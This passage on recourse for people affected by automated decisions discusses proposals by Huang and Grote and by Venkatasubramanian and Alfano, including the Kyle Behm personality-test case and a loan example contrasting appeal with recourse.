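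The number of questions must be limited because the answers could let people reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Applicants may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a real job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected because of his answers to a personality test. He knew his diagnosis but might not have realised it was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving applicants a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge, though they accept this would make explanations much more expensive.

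Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also want other people to share the work. They describe a hospital patient on a morphine drip whose insurer refuses to pay for a treatment it has labelled "non-routine". The patient can concentrate for only a few hours a day, so relatives or an appointed representative should be able to get the decision reversed. That example is an appeal, in which the representative can do nearly all the work. In recourse the applicant's own data have to change, so a relative helping the 65-year-old may have to provide the £3,000. She would get the loan, but the cost would shift to her relative, and the bank would still deduct points for age.
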